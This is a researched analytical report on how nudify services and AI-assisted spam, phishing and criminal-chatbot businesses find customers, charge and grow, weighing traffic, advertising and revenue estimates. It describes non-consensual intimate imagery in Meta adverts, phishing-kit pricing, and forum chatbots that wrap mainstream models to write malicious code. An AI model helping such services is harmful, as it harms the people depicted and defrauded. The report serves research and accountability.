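Links on other websites, social media and display adverts together brought in 36.2 million visits, or about 22% of the total. Nobody can trace the remaining visits to a particular link or advert. The 22% also includes visits from links that no seller paid for.

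However, direct visits are a poor guide to how people first heard of a site, because they include returning customers and clicks from some apps that do not pass on where the visitor came from. If each visit from a link or advert led to an average of 2.3 later direct visits, that would account for all 84.5 million direct visits. There is no evidence showing whether customers return that often. Search visits are a poor guide too, because somebody who sees a tool's name in a video may look it up afterwards.

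ISD's list also includes face-swap tools and photo and video editors that don't sell themselves as nudifiers but can produce sexual images of real people. Its ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month, whereas ten leading nudify sites Indicator tracks had a little over 10 million in October 2025. A few months' growth could hardly explain a fivefold gap, so the lists must cover different kinds of site. Some visitors in ISD's figures may have come for ordinary editing, so the figures may not describe nudify customers as well as they seem to.

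Promotion therefore matters, but ISD's figures aren't enough to determine how much. Promotion directly accounts for at most about a fifth of visits, and its full contribution could be several times larger.

### A service that lived on Instagram adverts

One service looks like the opposite case, because 404 Media reported that it drew 90% of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram. That figure covers three of its domains, which had about 240,000 visitors between them. ISD's ten busiest sites got about 855,000 visits from those two platforms, or 0.5% of their total. The share would reach only 3.3% even if every display advert in ISD's figures had run on Meta's platforms.

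Part of the contrast arises because the 90% covers only the three domains that appeared in the adverts and redirected visitors to the service. Hardly anybody would type in or search for a new address like that, and a returning customer could go straight to the main site. The share for the whole service may therefore have been lower. Even so, a little-known service could buy an audience of a couple of hundred thousand people from one company.

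The adverts were a form of abuse too. Most of the recent ones paused a video that a real woman had posted on Instagram or TikTok and showed the app creating a nude image of her. Some of the women were well-known performers, and others the reporter could not identify. Everyone who watched such an advert saw non-consensual intimate imagery, even without visiting the site.

More than 5,000 adverts had pointed to the three domains, and about 350 were still active when the reporter checked. Meta removed the adverts after a journalist flagged them, but around 230 copies promoting a fourth domain stayed up.

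### Meta's lawsuit

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind that service. According to The Next Web (2026), the company had run more than 87,000 adverts across at least 135 Facebook pages, and Meta said it had been acting against the company since 2023. Meta also announced new technology for detecting nudify adverts. It has since said it shares the web addresses of nudify services with other companies through Lantern, an information-sharing network.

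Outside counts are much lower than the 87,000 figure. Journalists who noticed this service found about 5,000 of its adverts, and Indicator found about 25,000 from all nudify services throughout 2025. The periods differ, but outside counts clearly include only some of the adverts Meta runs.

Indicator's totals since the lawsuit come from several audits:

| Period | Nudify adverts found on Meta's platforms |
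|---|---|
| Before 11 June 2025 | More than 10,000 |
| The next three months | 4,215 |
| From 10 September 2025 to late in the year | 9,156, for 11 tools |
| From 4 December 2025 to early 2026 | At least 4,431, for 13 websites and 6 apps |
| February to September 2026 | At least 11,336 |

Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online manipulation, reported the 4,215 adverts in Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*. The advertising continued after Meta announced its measures, but it is harder to tell whether it grew or shrank, because each audit depends on which services and search terms the researchers knew to look for. According to Indicator, some of the adverts led to services that never delivered the promised nudes, so the totals include scams on would-be abusers.

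Traffic to the leading sites did not fall either. Indicator found that visits to its ten leading sites were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, and visits to one site's main domain were more than double their earlier monthly average. But if large sites get few of their visitors from adverts, as ISD's estimates suggest, stricter advertising checks would barely affect their traffic. Smaller services that depend on adverts would be a better test of those checks, but nobody has published before-and-after figures for them.

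### What happens to the adverts now

Meta removes most of the adverts that researchers find. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) reports that the company eventually took down 85.7% of the 11,336 adverts it identified, leaving 1,616 untouched. Late removal does the advertiser little harm, because by then the advert has brought in visitors, some have bought credits, and the service can spend that money on a replacement advert from another page.

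Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its moderation, and Patane's findings give this some support. Patane found that adverts had moved from words such as "undress" to vaguer promises of "spicy" videos, with censored pictures hinting at what the videos would show. The pages running the adverts often used stock or AI-generated profile photos. Patane notes that Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* describes the same change of wording.

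New tactics don't explain the whole failure, though. At least 5,909 of the 11,336 adverts, or 52%, promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta could have caught these by checking them against the names it already had, without getting better at interpreting hints.

Adverts may also have faced weaker checks than ordinary posts. In tests that 404 Media reported in early 2025, the research group AI Forensics uploaded nude images to Facebook and Instagram as a normal user, and Meta promptly removed them. Meta did not remove the same images when the group submitted them as adverts. The tests came before the June 2025 measures, so Meta may screen adverts differently now.

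Some of the advertising reaches Meta through its own business partners. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) reported that about 7,600 nudify adverts had come through GatherOne, a Beijing company that connects Chinese advertisers with Meta. The count came from Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, which found that accounts in the network were still advertising. GatherOne says it produces more than 30,000 adverts a month. Meta told Bloomberg that it took "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who broke its rules risked cancelled adverts and financial penalties.

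Only about 40 adverts in Indicator's 2026 sample appeared to come from GatherOne, judging by similar names, so two investigations that year had each found thousands of adverts with little apparent overlap. In November, AI Forensics linked another 84,000 adverts to a network of apps that hid their sexual features from app-store reviewers. The Tech Transparency Project reported in September 2026 on Meta adverts containing apparent child sexual abuse material. Most of these adverts pointed to AI image or video apps, and the project confirmed that many of those apps could undress people in photos.

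Katie Paul, the organisation's director, argues that Meta could stop the adverts before they run but would lose revenue by doing so. The repeat offenders are consistent with that explanation, but also with a review system that fails to use the reports it receives. Evidence about Meta's motive would have to come from inside the company.

In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) on 18 November, US senators asked Meta to provide some of that evidence by 9 December. They asked how many adverts for such services Meta rejected, removed or restricted in each year from 2022 to 2026, and how many of those actions began with Meta's own checks instead of an outside report. Outside audits can count only adverts that ran, so they cannot tell whether a platform blocked nine adverts for every one that got through or blocked none.

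## How much money do nudify services make, and how reliable are the estimates?

Nudify services do not publish their sales, so nearly every public figure for their income is an outsider's estimate. The estimates range from about $5 million a year for a group of websites to $3.9 billion for a group of phone apps, and most of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

### The $36 million estimate for websites

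The widely quoted figure of $36 million a year comes from a review of 85 nudify sites that Lakatos led for Indicator in July 2025. Lakatos estimated that 18 of the sites had together taken between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. Doubling that range gives about $5 million to $36 million a year, so the widely quoted figure is the upper end. Lakatos based the estimate on the sites' prices, the traffic they sent to payment companies and an assumed share of visitors who went on to buy.

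Under the most generous assumptions, the 18 sites took in at most $36 million before paying affiliates, payment fees and computing costs. But the estimate leaves out 67 of the 85 sites and everything sold on Telegram, so the whole market could easily be larger.

The sevenfold range is roughly what to expect when nobody knows how many visitors pay. The 85 sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. If each buyer spends $10 in a month, revenue over six months is $2.6 million when 0.23% of visitors buy and $18.4 million when 1.7% do. The real shares for the 18 sites must be higher, since those sites had only part of the audience, but a small change in the share who buy still separates the two ends of the range.

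Other outlets also lose details when they repeat the estimate. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* gives the 18.5 million monthly visitors as a six-month total, which makes the sites' revenue per visitor look six times as high.

### What the app-store figures count

The totals for phone apps are much bigger. The January 2026 figure of $117 million comes from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. The group then published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* in October. Each time, its researchers searched the two stores and used AI-generated pictures of clothed women to test the apps they found. They then used data from the analytics firm AppMagic to add up the downloads and revenue of the apps that would undress the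 women.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers found apps | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 terms | Top 15 results for 14 terms |
| Apps counted | 102 listings | 38 listings | 135 apps |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
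| Revenue per download | $0.17 | $0.25 | $0.71 |

The 102 listings in January covered 64 different apps, because 38 apps were in both stores. The April list had far fewer listings but slightly more revenue. A few popular apps can earn more than dozens of small ones, so the total depends on which popular apps a search finds. The January report gives individual revenue figures for five apps, which together had made about $3.3 million, less than 3% of the $117 million.

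Revenue in the October count was 33 times the January figure, but nudify apps did not grow that much in nine months. The October searches included "AI photo editor", "AI video generator" and "AI try on", which people use to find ordinary photo-editing and clothing try-on apps. Apple and Google had also blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the 135 apps had to come from the remaining, mostly broader terms. The apps averaged 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue each, which is the scale of a mainstream product.

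AppMagic's figures cover everything customers bought in these apps, whatever they used them for. The total also includes the older sales of an editing app that added AI video only last year. Lifetime revenue doesn't fall when a developer fixes the problem, either. By April, two apps from the January list no longer produced nudes, but they still put women in bikinis, and the researchers still treated them as nudify apps.

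The size of the whole AI app market supports the same conclusion. According to Sensor Tower figures in *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth*, all AI apps worldwide, including ChatGPT, made a little over $5 billion in 2025, not counting most Chinese app stores. If the October total were income from abuse, 135 nudify apps would have earned about three quarters as much over their lifetimes as all AI apps earned in 2025.

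The category is also broad. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that it included tools that could add a bikini or lingerie, and that the researchers did not specify how many of the 135 could produce a full nude. Apple objected to the label for some editing apps. Sexualised pictures of a classmate in lingerie can do great harm, but people who buy an app that can make them do not necessarily buy it for that purpose. The Polish developer of a dress-up app told the researchers that it was never meant to undress anyone, and released an update to stop it from doing so. That app had more than 10 million downloads and a little over $100,000 in revenue, about a cent per download.

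Some of the money surely comes from abuse. In April, the researchers found an app whose paying subscribers could use a template called "AI remove clothes", with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. In 2025, Offlimits had found no apps in either store specifically aimed at making nudes. Apps openly built for that purpose may be uncommon, or Offlimits may have missed them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake feature only after installation. Searches for nudify terms could miss many of these, so a study can count too few apps even when its revenue estimate is far too high.

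Nobody has measured what share of the $3.9 billion in revenue came from customers who paid to undress somebody. If it were 1%, the apps would have earned $39 million from abuse over several years, and if it were 10%, $390 million. The app-store totals therefore can't narrow down the industry's income.

These estimates can still mislead. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrote that the two companies had made a combined $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". The $3.9 billion is AppMagic's figure for the apps' revenue, and the stores take a commission of up to 30%. If the figure is before commission, Apple and Google received at most about $1.2 billion. The Tech Transparency Project had also left Grok out of its April count because the app refused to undress the women in the test photos.

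### Has the audience grown?

Visitor numbers look easier to compare than revenue, since several groups have published them.

| Source | Period | Sites or providers | Visitors a month | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 706,000 |
| Lakatos | Six months to mid-2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | 218,000 |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | 222,000 |

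The visitor totals fell by almost a quarter in two years and then more than doubled in less than one, mostly because the studies counted different lists of sites. The average site in ISD's sample had almost the same number of visitors as the average site in the Lakatos review, and ISD's total is larger because its list is about twice as long. ISD's list also includes general editing tools, and one site accounted for 9 million of its 40.1 million visitors, so including or excluding a single site could change the total by more than a fifth.

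Graphika's list was short and had a high average, perhaps because it concentrated on well-known providers. None of the lists is complete. ISD looked only at sites that ordinary search engines could find, and expects the true scale to be substantially larger.

The totals also don't measure how many people use these services. Murphy reported Graphika's figure as 24 million people, but unique visitors are counted separately for each site, so someone who tries three tools in a month probably appears three times in the sum. Visits include every return by the same person, which is how ISD's ten busiest sites could have more visits in a month than all 181 sites had unique visitors.

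Estimating growth requires measuring the same sites at least twice. The best available figure comes from Indicator, which tracked ten leading sites and found a 4% rise between spring and October 2025. If that trend continued, growth would be about 8% a year, far short of doubling.

Traffic to individual sites changed more than the total did. The large service whose traffic more than doubled had 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October, a gain of about a million, while the ten sites together gained about 400,000. If that service was one of the ten, as seems likely, the other nine lost roughly 600,000 visits in total. Customers may have switched services, or the operator may have redirected visitors from its other domains to the main one.

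Ten established sites are also a poor guide to the whole market, because a service that opened during those six months would not appear among them. Revenue could also grow while visits stayed stable if sellers persuaded more visitors to pay or charged them more for video.

### One operator's budget

The closest thing to an inside figure comes from a whistleblower, who told the German magazine Der Spiegel that one of the best-known nudify services had an annual budget of around $3.5 million, according to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. Der Spiegel also found evidence that the service's operator owned at least ten other nudify services, whose monthly views ranged from hundreds of thousands to several million.

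An operator that spends its full $3.5 million annual budget must take in about that much, unless its owners are covering losses. That is about 70% of $5 million, the low end of the range for the 18 websites. The low end therefore looks too low, provided that most of this operator's sales came from sites among the 18 and that the whistleblower was right. The budget figure comes from the whistleblower alone, an anonymous former insider, and the published summary does not break it down into staff, computing and marketing.

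Better records probably exist. Meta must know what Joy Timeline paid for its adverts, so its lawsuit against the company could eventually reveal a marketing budget, though the figures reported so far don't include any amounts of money.

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded publicly, and ISD found wallet addresses on 20 of the 181 sites it studied. Adding up the money sent to those wallets would give a minimum for some sellers' income, but ISD published no such total. This method would also miss many payments, because several payment companies create a new address for each purchase.

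Company accounts are less promising. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none had a simple, single-country structure with transparent ownership. The operator of one of the busiest sites used one company to collect customers' money and another to provide the service, so either company's accounts would show only part of the business.

### Numbers that only the sellers have

Revenue estimates depend most on the conversion rate, the share of visitors who pay. If each buyer spent $10 a month, an audience of 40.1 million a month would bring in about $10 million a year at a 0.2% conversion rate and $96 million at 2%. Both rates are plausible, but applying either to ISD's whole list would be a mistake because many visitors to general editing sites had no intention of buying a fake nude.

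How much a customer is worth depends on churn, the share of customers who cancel each month. On a $10 monthly plan, the average customer stays two months and pays $20 if half of subscribers cancel each month, but stays ten months and pays $100 if a tenth do. The seller with the lower churn can therefore spend five times as much to win each customer. The whistleblower's operator seems to have wanted repeat customers across many sites, which would help explain why it bought rivals, but nobody has published a cancellation rate.

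Profit margins are just as unclear. In the worked example, $158 of every $400 in sales was left before staff and development costs. At that rate, which depends on an assumed cost per image, sales of $36 million would leave about $14 million before those costs, and sales of $5 million would leave about $2 million.

The website estimates exclude Telegram, where ISD counted at least 36 nudify bots and two large public channels for the resulting images, each with around 74,000 members. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives*, which describes research by AI Forensics, reports that sellers charged €20 to €50 for access to archives of intimate images, or subscriptions from €5 a month. The researchers found 24,671 active users in the groups they studied, which were at least partly Spanish and Italian. If all of them paid for the cheapest subscription, the sellers would earn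 about €1.5 million a year. Most users probably do not pay, and some of the money would not be income from nudify tools because the archives also include real images.

The app-store figures may include some of the bots' income without identifying it. Many bots take Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple or Google. An analytics firm would presumably record the purchase as revenue for Telegram, and it could not tell from its data that the customer spent the Stars on a fake nude.

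## Do spam and fraud services grow in the same way?

People who buy credits on a nudify site are paying for a picture, while people who rent a phishing kit, a package of fake login pages and messages for stealing passwords, expect to make more money than the kit costs. This difference affects how sellers find customers, what they charge and whether they have any reason to give things away. This section starts with spam because researchers have seen real sales records from spam businesses but not from nudify services.

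### Spam before generative AI

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how many spam emails it takes to make a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by a criminal operator). They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the computers sending the spam, and edited those orders so that the emails linked to the researchers' own copies of the advertised sites. The copies collected no card details and installed nothing harmful.

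Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 visits to the purchase page. The researchers counted these visits as sales, or about one sale for every 12.5 million emails. The average order was close to $100, and the total was $2,731.88.

At the time, hiring a spammer cost a little under $80 per million emails, so a campaign of this size would have cost more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the advertiser kept about half of the sales, and calculated that sending would have to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to break even. They suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so never paid the market price. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the campaign's revenue might have been $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously.

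Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. Still, their result explains why old-fashioned spam came in such enormous quantities. So few recipients bought anything that spammers could make money only if sending was nearly free.

Storm also used spam to grow. Some of its emails tried to get readers to run a program that would add their computer to the botnet, and 541 computers ran the harmless program that researchers had substituted for it. From this, Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm could gain between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day. Each newly infected computer could send more spam, so this growth loop runs through victims instead of customers.

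Four years later, in *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed the accounts of three Russian pharmacy programmes of the kind that spammers advertised. The owners had fallen out, hacked each other and leaked the data. Each programme ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery, while independent affiliates brought in customers for a commission of 30% to 40%.

| | GlavMed | SpamIt | RX-Promotion |
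|---|---|---|---|
| Who could become an affiliate | Anyone | People with an invitation | Anyone |
| Active affiliates | 1,037 | 305 | 415 |
| Sales in the leaked records | $81 million | $92 million | $12 million |
| Median affiliate's commission in a year | $292 | $3,320 | $428 |
| Share of revenue from repeat orders | 27% | 38% | 9% to 23% |

The top 10% of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of each programme's revenue, and the top five each earned more than $1 million in a year. The biggest earner made $4.6 million from web advertising, without relying on email. McCoy and colleagues calculated that stopping the three to ten highest-earning affiliates would have affected 25% to 40% of a programme's revenue.

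The owners of RX-Promotion, one of these programmes, kept 16% of its revenue, according to its balance sheets for seven months of 2010. Commissions took 38%, drugs and delivery 18%, payment processing 13%, and other costs the rest.

Nudify services pay similar commissions, from 25% to 50%, so a handful of promoters may bring in most of their affiliate sales too. No leaked accounts exist to check this. Gibson and colleagues found that the nudify programmes they looked at accepted only selected promoters, which may be because selected promoters sell more. In the pharmacy records, an active affiliate in SpamIt, which required an invitation, brought in roughly three times as much each week as one in the two open programmes.

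### What AI changes in spam

Spammers varied their messages long before language models existed. The Storm botnet assembled each email from templates and word lists so that no two were quite the same. A language model can also tailor each message to its recipient.

The best-documented example is a bot that the security company SentinelOne named AkiraBot. According to SentinelOne's *AkiraBot*, the bot posts messages in the contact forms and customer-service chats of small businesses' websites. It gives an OpenAI model some text from each site and has it write a sales pitch that mentions what the business does. SentinelOne found logs listing more than 420,000 websites targeted since September 2024 and says at least 80,000 of them received a message, though some of those messages may have gone unread.

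All the messages advertise the same service, which promises to improve a website's search ranking. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* gives its price as about $30 a month and calls it a scam. The operator hopes the people who receive the spam will pay for this service, and does not seem to earn anything from the bot directly. Every version that SentinelOne found used the same proxy account, which suggests that one person or group built the tool and kept it for their own use.

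Writing the pitches with AI was cheap. If a small language model wrote each one for 0.03 cents (an assumed figure), pitches for all 420,000 sites would cost about $126, which five customers would cover by paying for a single month. The operator also had other costs, including services that helped the bot pass as a human visitor.

At 0.03 cents each, a million AkiraBot messages cost $300 to write, nearly four times what it cost to send a million emails in 2008. If AkiraBot had sold at Storm's rate, its 420,000 sites would almost certainly have produced no customers, because Storm needed about 30 times as many messages for one sale. Writing a fresh pitch for each recipient therefore makes sense only if far more people respond or far more messages get past the filters. SentinelOne expects more messages to get past them, since a filter cannot simply look for repeated wording, but it did not have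 the operator's sales figures.

The operator probably began with fixed messages and added the language model later. The business's oldest web address dates from January 2022, and SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023 that matches text in the bot's template file. Many five-star reviews of the search service came from accounts whose only earlier review was posted one to five days before. SentinelOne suspects that the operator generated some of these reviews but could not be certain.

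AI text is also unnecessary for some kinds of spam. The network that promoted a nudify service on X used only 16 templates, and had so many accounts that losing a few hardly mattered. AI writing is worth paying for when repetition is a bigger obstacle for spammers than the supply of accounts.

Operators can earn from AI spam in other ways. Trend Micro, a security company, investigated one man who posed as an American patriot online and used scripts to have Google's Gemini model write his posts in the voice of a military veteran. He had moved to AI-made images in September 2025 and then to text written entirely by AI. He promoted a cryptocurrency token to his audience, and he also used Gemini to help with hacking and stealing passwords. Trend Micro concluded that the model had put "team-scale work within reach of a solo operator". If so, AI may reduce the market for spam services, because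 people can do the work themselves instead of hiring somebody.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases the company investigated, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and a probable task scam from Cambodia. Task scams offer people easy paid work online and then find reasons to ask them for money.

### Phishing kits on subscription

In September 2025, a US court order let Microsoft seize 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, which Microsoft (2025) called the fastest-growing tool for stealing passwords to its Microsoft 365 office software. Subscribers got ready-written emails, copies of Microsoft's pages and a tool that accepted up to 9,000 target addresses a day. Microsoft said the sellers advertised in a Telegram group with more than 850 members. Some members were surely only looking, and others may have been researchers, so the group's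 size is only an upper limit on the number of customers in it.

A subscriber who used the full allowance could reach 270,000 addresses in 30 days. Assuming one recipient in 10,000 gave up a password, that would yield 27 accounts a month. That success rate would be more than a thousand times Storm's, but a phisher has to get people to log in to something they already use, which is much easier than persuading them to buy pills from a stranger.

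Prices can be far higher than on nudify sites, where the cheapest plans cost between $1 and $30. EvilTokens, a newer service that also targeted Microsoft 365 accounts, charged between $600 and $1,500 depending on the plan, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Huntress. EvilTokens advertised openly on Telegram, as RaccoonO365 had, and offered lures that AI tailored to each victim.

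An AI-powered phishing service broke into more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Helps Take Down Massive Automated, AI-Powered Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026). The service also used AI to read through the stolen inboxes and find the most valuable targets. Police arrested two people and the authorities seized dozens of websites, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (2026).

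Nobody has published the number of EvilTokens customers, but a hypothetical example shows why they might have accepted the price. If 200 customers had each paid once and shared the 12,000 inboxes equally, each would have had 60 inboxes for between $10 and $25 apiece. An inbox at a company that pays large invoices could be worth thousands of times that to a fraudster. Customers like these don't need a free trial to accept the price, as long as they believe that the kit works.

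AI adds little to the seller's costs at these prices. At the same assumed 0.03 cents a message, tailored text for 9,000 emails a day would cost $2.70, or $81 a month. That is 14% of the price of the cheapest EvilTokens plan, and few customers would use the maximum every day.

Other cases indicate the scale of these services but not how the sellers were paid. In June 2026 the FBI acted against a phishing service that had used more than a million web addresses to steal card details and passwords (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*). The authorities seized servers, Telegram bots and money. In October, Microsoft moved against a marketplace for phishing kits and stolen cloud accounts. The number of messages comes from the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages*.

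That marketplace sold stolen accounts alongside phishing tools. A fraudster could buy a kit, steal accounts with it and sell them there, and another customer could use those accounts for further scams. As with Storm, the victims supply what the next campaign needs. Nudify services have a weaker version of this loop, in which the victim's image advertises the tool. A phishing email cannot advertise the kit that produced it, because it only works if the reader believes it came from someone other than the fraudster.

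### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on underground forums began to offer chatbots that would write malicious code and scam emails. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services in 13,353 listings on nine forums and marketplaces from November 2022 to October 2023. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of services rose from two to 12 in July and August.

| How the service charged | Services | Price |
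|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | 8 | About $65 to $199 |
| One payment | 4 | $10, $150, or 10 tokens of a forum's own currency |
| By the message | 2 | 78 cents for 50 messages; $10 for 100 |

Lin and colleagues tried to obtain all of these services, with approval from their university's ethics board. They always asked for a free copy first and paid only if the seller refused. They got nine working samples, two of them free. Three sellers, including the one behind the best-known service, WormGPT, took their payment and sent nothing. Other buyers reported the same on the forums. One seller grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well the product performed, and declined to sell.

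Of the chatbots the researchers bought, two ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two on older OpenAI models. Their sellers were mostly offering instructions and a chat window for someone else's model. Such a product is easy to copy, so prices are low. One seller advertised that his chatbot was cheaper than WormGPT and performed better.

Buyers could also get similar chatbots for free, as Lin and colleagues found 198 public projects with such abilities on two ordinary chatbot-sharing platforms. On one platform, the malicious projects had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular harmless ones. A few enthusiasts could account for many of these uses, but there was clearly demand for free versions. A chatbot seller with free rivals therefore has less to gain from offering a sample than a nudify site that gives away three images and can expect some users to pay for more.

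WormGPT is the only one of the 14 whose income Lin and colleagues could estimate. They found two cryptocurrency addresses its seller used, which received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month.

The seller received $26,783 in 27 Bitcoin payments, an average of $992, and $1,542 in 57 Ethereum payments, an average of $27. Neither average is close to the listed price of €109 a month. Lin and colleagues wrote that the amounts were in line with the seller's prices, and the larger ones may have been for longer access. The small ones are harder to explain. The 84 payments almost certainly came from no more than 84 customers, some of whom, like the researchers, presumably received nothing. The seller closed the project soon afterwards and blamed media attention.

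WormGPT became famous around the world with a few dozen paying customers, while one large nudify service had nearly two million visits in a month. News coverage of criminal chatbots in 2023 gave a much better picture of what sellers promised than of how many people bought.

The need for a special criminal chatbot may have shrunk since then, because criminals who can run their attacks with a mainstream model have little reason to pay an anonymous forum seller for a worse one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used the company's ordinary Claude models for hacking, in some cases through access stolen from other customers. Anthropic judged that individuals were now running multi-victim campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

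### Rented faces, cloned voices and escrow

Some fraudsters need to look like somebody else on a video call, or sound like a victim's relative or boss on the phone. A seller can rent them software that swaps their face or voice as they speak. Renting by the week or month suits this use better than buying credits, because a romance scammer needs the same false face for every conversation with the victim, perhaps for months, while someone who makes a fake nude can keep the finished file.

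Specialist sellers also compete with tools that customers can build themselves. Anthropic found a user in Iran who had built a voice-cloning system with Claude's help and copied the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda. A fraudster could use a cloned voice just as easily, so a rental service has to offer more than the voice itself, such as reliability during live calls or customer support.

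Sellers of any of these tools may keep the buyer's money and deliver nothing, as Lin and colleagues found. Escrow is the usual solution. The buyer pays the marketplace operator, who holds the money until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived, then passes it to the seller and keeps a fee. Sellers may also have to leave a deposit, which the operator can use to compensate buyers they cheat.

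Some marketplaces on Telegram are called guarantee markets. The best known was Huione Guarantee, a largely Chinese-language market where sellers offered money laundering, stolen personal data and face-swapping software until Telegram closed it in May 2025. Unlike a single service, a guarantee market grows because more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers. The operator earns a little from each trade without making anything. A seller of face-swapping software can also reach customers who came to buy something else, without paying to advertise to them.

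Some fraud sellers on Telegram don't need an intermediary. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who sold stolen card records through an app inside Telegram. Each record came with the cardholder's details, and a map showed where the victims lived. Buyers could receive the records immediately, so there was less to dispute. The hacker used Claude, through a stolen access key, for some of the shop's development.

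### Where the AI is real and where it is a selling point

The evidence of AI use is strongest, and beyond reasonable doubt, in cases where investigators saw the code, the logs or the model's records. SentinelOne had AkiraBot's scripts and some of the messages it wrote, and OpenAI disabled the bot's access key after its own investigation. Trend Micro had the scripts behind the fake patriot. Anthropic could see what the card seller had asked Claude to do.

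The criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues obtained did use language models, and some produced working malicious code. But only about two in five of the 212 services and public projects could write phishing emails, and fewer than one in five could build a scam website. At the time, a service advertised as AI might be a capable tool or an ordinary model with a new name, or it might not use AI at all.

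The question is harder to answer for phishing kits, because sellers now routinely advertise them as "AI-powered". Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes one such kit, and Maundrill's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (2026) describes another that includes an "AI Studio". The AI Studio clearly exists, but we can't infer from that how many customers use it, or whether their emails work any better than the ready-made ones that came with RaccoonO365.

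EvilTokens is the strongest candidate for a service that grew because of AI, although the most quoted figure for it is weak evidence. SC Media reports that the service's attacks rose by 1,380% in early 2026 compared with a year before, largely because of AI. But the security company Sekoia published its analysis of EvilTokens only in March 2026, so the service may have been tiny or new a year earlier, and almost any growth from a small base produces a huge percentage. EvilTokens also abused a genuine Microsoft sign-in process to get past the extra security check most companies rely on, which might have attracted many customers even without AI.

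Cisco Talos' *ARToken* offers a better comparison. It notes that Microsoft had seen much higher success rates than in earlier attacks that used the same sign-in trick, so something other than the trick must have improved. Tailored emails could plausibly explain the increase, but so could the automation that took over once a victim had logged in, which arrived at the same time.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group described a move towards using AI on an industrial scale. These findings concern attackers' own use of AI, so they do not show that AI features help a seller win customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the people OpenAI investigates typically use AI together with older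 tools such as websites and social media accounts. The phishing kits fit this pattern, because customers pay for a complete system and AI writes part of it.

### How these services compare with nudify services

| | Nudify services | Spam and fraud services |
|---|---|---|
| Free trials | 14 of 20 sites gave something away | 3 of 14 criminal chatbots came with a free copy |
| Referral rewards | 5 of 20 sites gave credits for each new account | Pharmacy affiliates got 5% of the sales of affiliates they recruited |
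| Resale | 5 of 20 sites sold access to the model | EvilTokens had control panels for affiliates |
| Trust | The buyer sees a blurred result | Free copies, forum reviews, escrow |
| Repeat purchase | Credits and monthly plans | Subscriptions; 27% and 38% of revenue at two pharmacy programmes |

The samples in this table are small and come from different years, so the exact shares matter less than the direction.

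Free trials are the clearest difference. Nudify sites offer them to every visitor, while forum sellers mainly gave free copies, known as "vouch copies", to win over people whose opinions other buyers would read. Free trials are also riskier for forum sellers. A nudify site can blur a free image until the user pays, but a customer who can use a phishing kit for one day already has what they came for. An open trial would also let in researchers and police, which worries sellers who refuse customers for asking too many questions.

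Three chatbots came with free copies, including the only two that charged by the message. Those two were also the most like nudify sites, because their price was low and a buyer could judge them from a single reply. This suggests that whether a service offers a free trial depends less on whether it is for fraud than on how cheap it is to try and how quickly the customer can see a result.

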